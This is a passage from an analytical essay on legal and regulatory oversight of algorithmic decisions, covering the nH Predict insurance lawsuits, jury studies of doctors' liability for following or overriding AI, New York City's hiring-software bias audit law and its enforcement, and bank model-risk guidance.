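
### The suits over nH Predict

The best-known dispute over such decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing that patient with millions of earlier ones. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the predictions to end payment too early. Both patients had Medicare Advantage, private insurance that the federal government funds mainly for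 people over 65. Customers of another insurer, Humana, brought a similar suit in Kentucky.

UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. But the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth's employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Employees with that target have little freedom to depart from the software's prediction, even if they read a patient's file carefully.

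The Minnesota complaint alleges an error rate of over 90%, because patients won that share of appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those who did may have had unusually strong cases, so their success rate does not show how many of the other refusals were wrong. If both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than two of every 1,000 refusals. As in Michigan, the high rate of successful appeals was a reason to check the other decisions.

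In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. As in the Uber case, the main question is who made the decision, and the families may not need to prove how often the tool was wrong. If they win, UnitedHealth could comply without improving the tool's predictions, either by giving its doctors a larger role or by changing the wording of its documents.

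### Whether liability pushes doctors toward the tool

Doctors face a different pressure because patients can sue them for negligence. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws requiring human oversight can turn the human into a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. That person may be blamed either for overriding the software or for following it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that these two risks are unequal.

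In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient toward doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

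Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge radiologists' liability in a 2025 experiment with about 1,300 American adults. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer and whose patient was suing. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| | No AI | AI also missed it | AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
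| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse after overruling a correct AI warning. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the radiologist looked only slightly better than with no AI, and that difference could be chance. Once a hospital has installed such a tool, fear of liability therefore pushes doctors toward accepting its warnings. They have less to fear from a false alarm, because the burden falls mostly on patients who have unnecessary scans and on whoever pays for them.

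The effect on whether doctors adopt the tool is less clear. In the brain-bleed figures, having AI makes the average missed case harder to defend if the AI flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds the radiologist missed. But a radiologist who uses a good tool should also miss fewer bleeds, and so face fewer lawsuits.

These experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are also about treating doctors, whereas a doctor who reviews claims for an insurer has less reason to fear a malpractice suit and may worry more about the employer's targets.

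Information about the tool's errors can reduce the pressure on doctors to accept every warning. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI raised false alarms, fewer sided with the patient against a radiologist who had overruled the AI, although the effect was small in the lung-cancer case. A hospital that measures its tool's false alarms therefore gives its doctors evidence to defend a reasonable override.

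Htin also argues that a developer that fails to correct a known fault should count as negligent, because updating software costs much less than recalling a physical product. Under that rule, the maker of the risk score that Obermeyer studied would have had to correct it once the company's own test had confirmed the bias. But the company might then have preferred not to run the test, like the lender in the Colorado example.

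## New York City's audits of hiring software

The company behind the biased health score repeated the researchers' test voluntarily. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, has since July 2023 required employers that use certain hiring software to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. But an employer that publishes a bad result can keep using the same tool.

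### What employers must do

The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules define this phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

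The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, and must compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer posts a summary of the audit on its website. It must also notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool (Pivot Point Security, 2026). According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, the notice covers the qualifications the tool assesses, the data it uses and how to request an alternative process. The employer does not have to grant that request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Each violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per day, and applicants cannot sue under the law.

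### What an impact ratio measures

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.73 |

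The ratio of selection rates is 0.86 for women compared with men, and also for Black applicants compared with white applicants. Only a comparison by both race and sex shows how much less often the tool selects Black women. Federal regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible discriminatory effect. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not require employers to meet it.

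The ratio does not measure whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that chose 30% of each group by lottery would have a perfect ratio of 1 and be useless for finding good employees. The ratio also does not show what causes a gap. The tool might mark people down for career breaks, which may or may not matter for the job. Because the audit covers only race and sex, a tool could reject every applicant over 50 without affecting the published figures.

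For tools that score applicants, auditors instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 90 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.11.

Missing data can change the result just as much. Suppose another 50 people applied to the first employer without giving their race or sex. If all 50 were Black women and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for Black women would fall from 0.73 to 0.59. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to published audits, 83% of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios that could be tested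 might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, and the students had up to 30 minutes per search. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

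The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a covered tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may be waiting for an auditor, have kept its audit private, or never have heard of the requirement. Some employers send notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs. Others post audits where few people would look. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

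Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The results differ partly because the first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. One report can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. The later collection also included audits posted by the companies that sell the tools.

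Many of the audits were poor evidence about the employer that published them. The rules let an employer use data pooled from other companies with the same tool, so its audit may include little or no data on its own applicants. If there is not enough real data, the auditor can use test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would tend to produce ratios near 1 regardless of how the real tool behaved. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

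### How employers could avoid the duty

Whether a tool is covered depends partly on how the employer uses it. If an employer weights a tool's score at 40% and the interview and work experience at 30% each, the law applies because the score counts most. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for experience, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and still has a large influence. Nobody outside the company can see these weights. Colorado's broader 2026 Act would cover both arrangements.

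An employer that accepts that the law covers it may still prefer not to publish its audit results. The maximum fine for a single violation that lasts all year is $547,500, so an employer that sees a 1% chance of being caught would expect to pay at most $5,475. If publishing a ratio of 0.73 would raise its risk of a $1 million discrimination settlement by one percentage point, the expected cost of publishing would be $10,000. The law offers no cure defence or self-testing privilege to reduce that cost.

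Some evidence suggests that employers reason this way. In a companion study to Wright's, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. If employers withhold bad results, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

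Connecticut will give employers a better reason to test hiring software for bias. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that a law taking effect in October 2027 lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge discrimination claims. An employer can therefore use a careful test in its defence. But Connecticut does not require testing, and it is unknown how much weight courts will give such tests.

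New York City's law relies on job seekers to penalise employers for bad audit results by applying elsewhere. That is unrealistic if trained students struggle to find the audits in half an hour. The reports they did find contained tables of rates and ratios with too little explanation to help anyone decide whether to apply.

Some employers stopped using the software because of the law, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. These employers chose to return to human decisions. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters.

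### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she described an "education-first approach" and reported few complaints.

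The department received only two complaints in the law's first two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). This is weak evidence that employers are complying, because a rejected applicant can rarely tell how much weight the employer gave a score, and complaining was difficult. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of those two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

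The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditors' independence and the data they used. This comparison leaves out employers that published no audit.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the city's response. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits of hiring software and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It agreed to track complaints, examine audits more thoroughly and seek technical help from another city office. But it refused to investigate why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. It cited limited resources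 and a lack of evidence of widespread violations, though it had done little to look for them.

Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the department start investigations on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department had this power but rarely used it.

The department has since become more active. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over in January 2026 and focused first on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In a settlement with food delivery platforms that month, one company agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers whose accounts it had allegedly deactivated wrongly. The department also uses monthly reports from companies to monitor compliance, which it did not do when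 enforcing the hiring law.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the department to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. These steps could raise the chance of a fine, but they would not make employers fix a biased tool.

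### How bank regulators treat models

US banks also have to test their models, but supervisors examine banks regularly, whether or not anyone complains. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks validate a model, generally before first using it, and monitor it afterwards.

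Under the guidance, validating a model includes examining its design, assumptions and data, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. If the model's performance falls outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding it. An employer using this method would compare its hiring tool's scores with new employees' later performance, but it would have no outcomes for rejected applicants, as with jailed defendants.

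The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent and have enough influence in the bank to get a model changed. New York's auditors are supposed to be independent, but nobody has to act on their findings. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. They can study how the vendor developed the model and monitor its results.

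The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its advice is to concentrate on the models that matter most to their business. It is explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI. The regulators expect banks to decide for themselves what controls the excluded systems need. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including these two kinds. That request was still pending in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). If a bank replaced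 a conventional credit score with a language model, the guidance would not cover the new model, even though language models can be less consistent. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules, so it would not cover programs like the one that refused Ruth.

Banks have their own reasons to test, since they lose money when a model underestimates the risk of a loan. But the guidance is mainly about financial harm to the bank, and a bank could follow it closely and still miss the applicants it refused who would have repaid. Those refusals cost the bank some profit but never appear among its bad debts. The guidance also only recommends practices, and is not evidence that supervised banks make fewer mistakes.

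### What would turn an audit into a repair

The law would have to cover the tool that selected Black women at 0.73 times the rate of white men before the tool would be repaired. Coverage could depend on something easy to verify, such as whether the software scores or ranks applicants. The law could also require an employer that claimed an exemption to file a short statement listing its tools and the reason for the exemption. The department could then tell an exempt employer from one that was ignoring the law.

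The auditor would also need help from the vendor and the employer's own results, including the cutoff it uses. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, but it could forbid employers to use a tool whose vendor refuses access. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem more directly by requiring developers to test and monitor their systems.

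Next, somebody has to act on the result. A rule might give the employer 90 days to change the tool, stop using it, or show that whatever causes the gap predicts job performance. This would be better than requiring every ratio to reach 0.8, which an employer could achieve by, for example, selecting more people at random. Suppose the auditor finds that the tool lowers applicants' scores for career breaks, and that people with such breaks perform just as well once hired. If the vendor removes that factor and the tool then selects 52 of the 200 Black women, the ratio rises to 0.87. The employer could also invite the applicants it had wrongly screened out to apply again. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring but, unlike New York, it does not require an annual audit.

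Finally, the regulator has to look for violations. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public register in a standard format and keep old versions available. The department could also inspect a random sample of employers, including those that have published nothing. If it caught one violator in ten each year, the expected fine in the earlier example would rise from $5,475 to as much as $54,750, above the $10,000 expected cost of publishing.

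Stricter enforcement would probably persuade more employers to abandon the software instead of repairing it. The city could reduce that incentive by requiring employers to publish the same ratios for all hiring, with or without software. Employers could calculate these ratios from their hiring records, and applicants would learn whether returning to human recruiters had made selection fairer.
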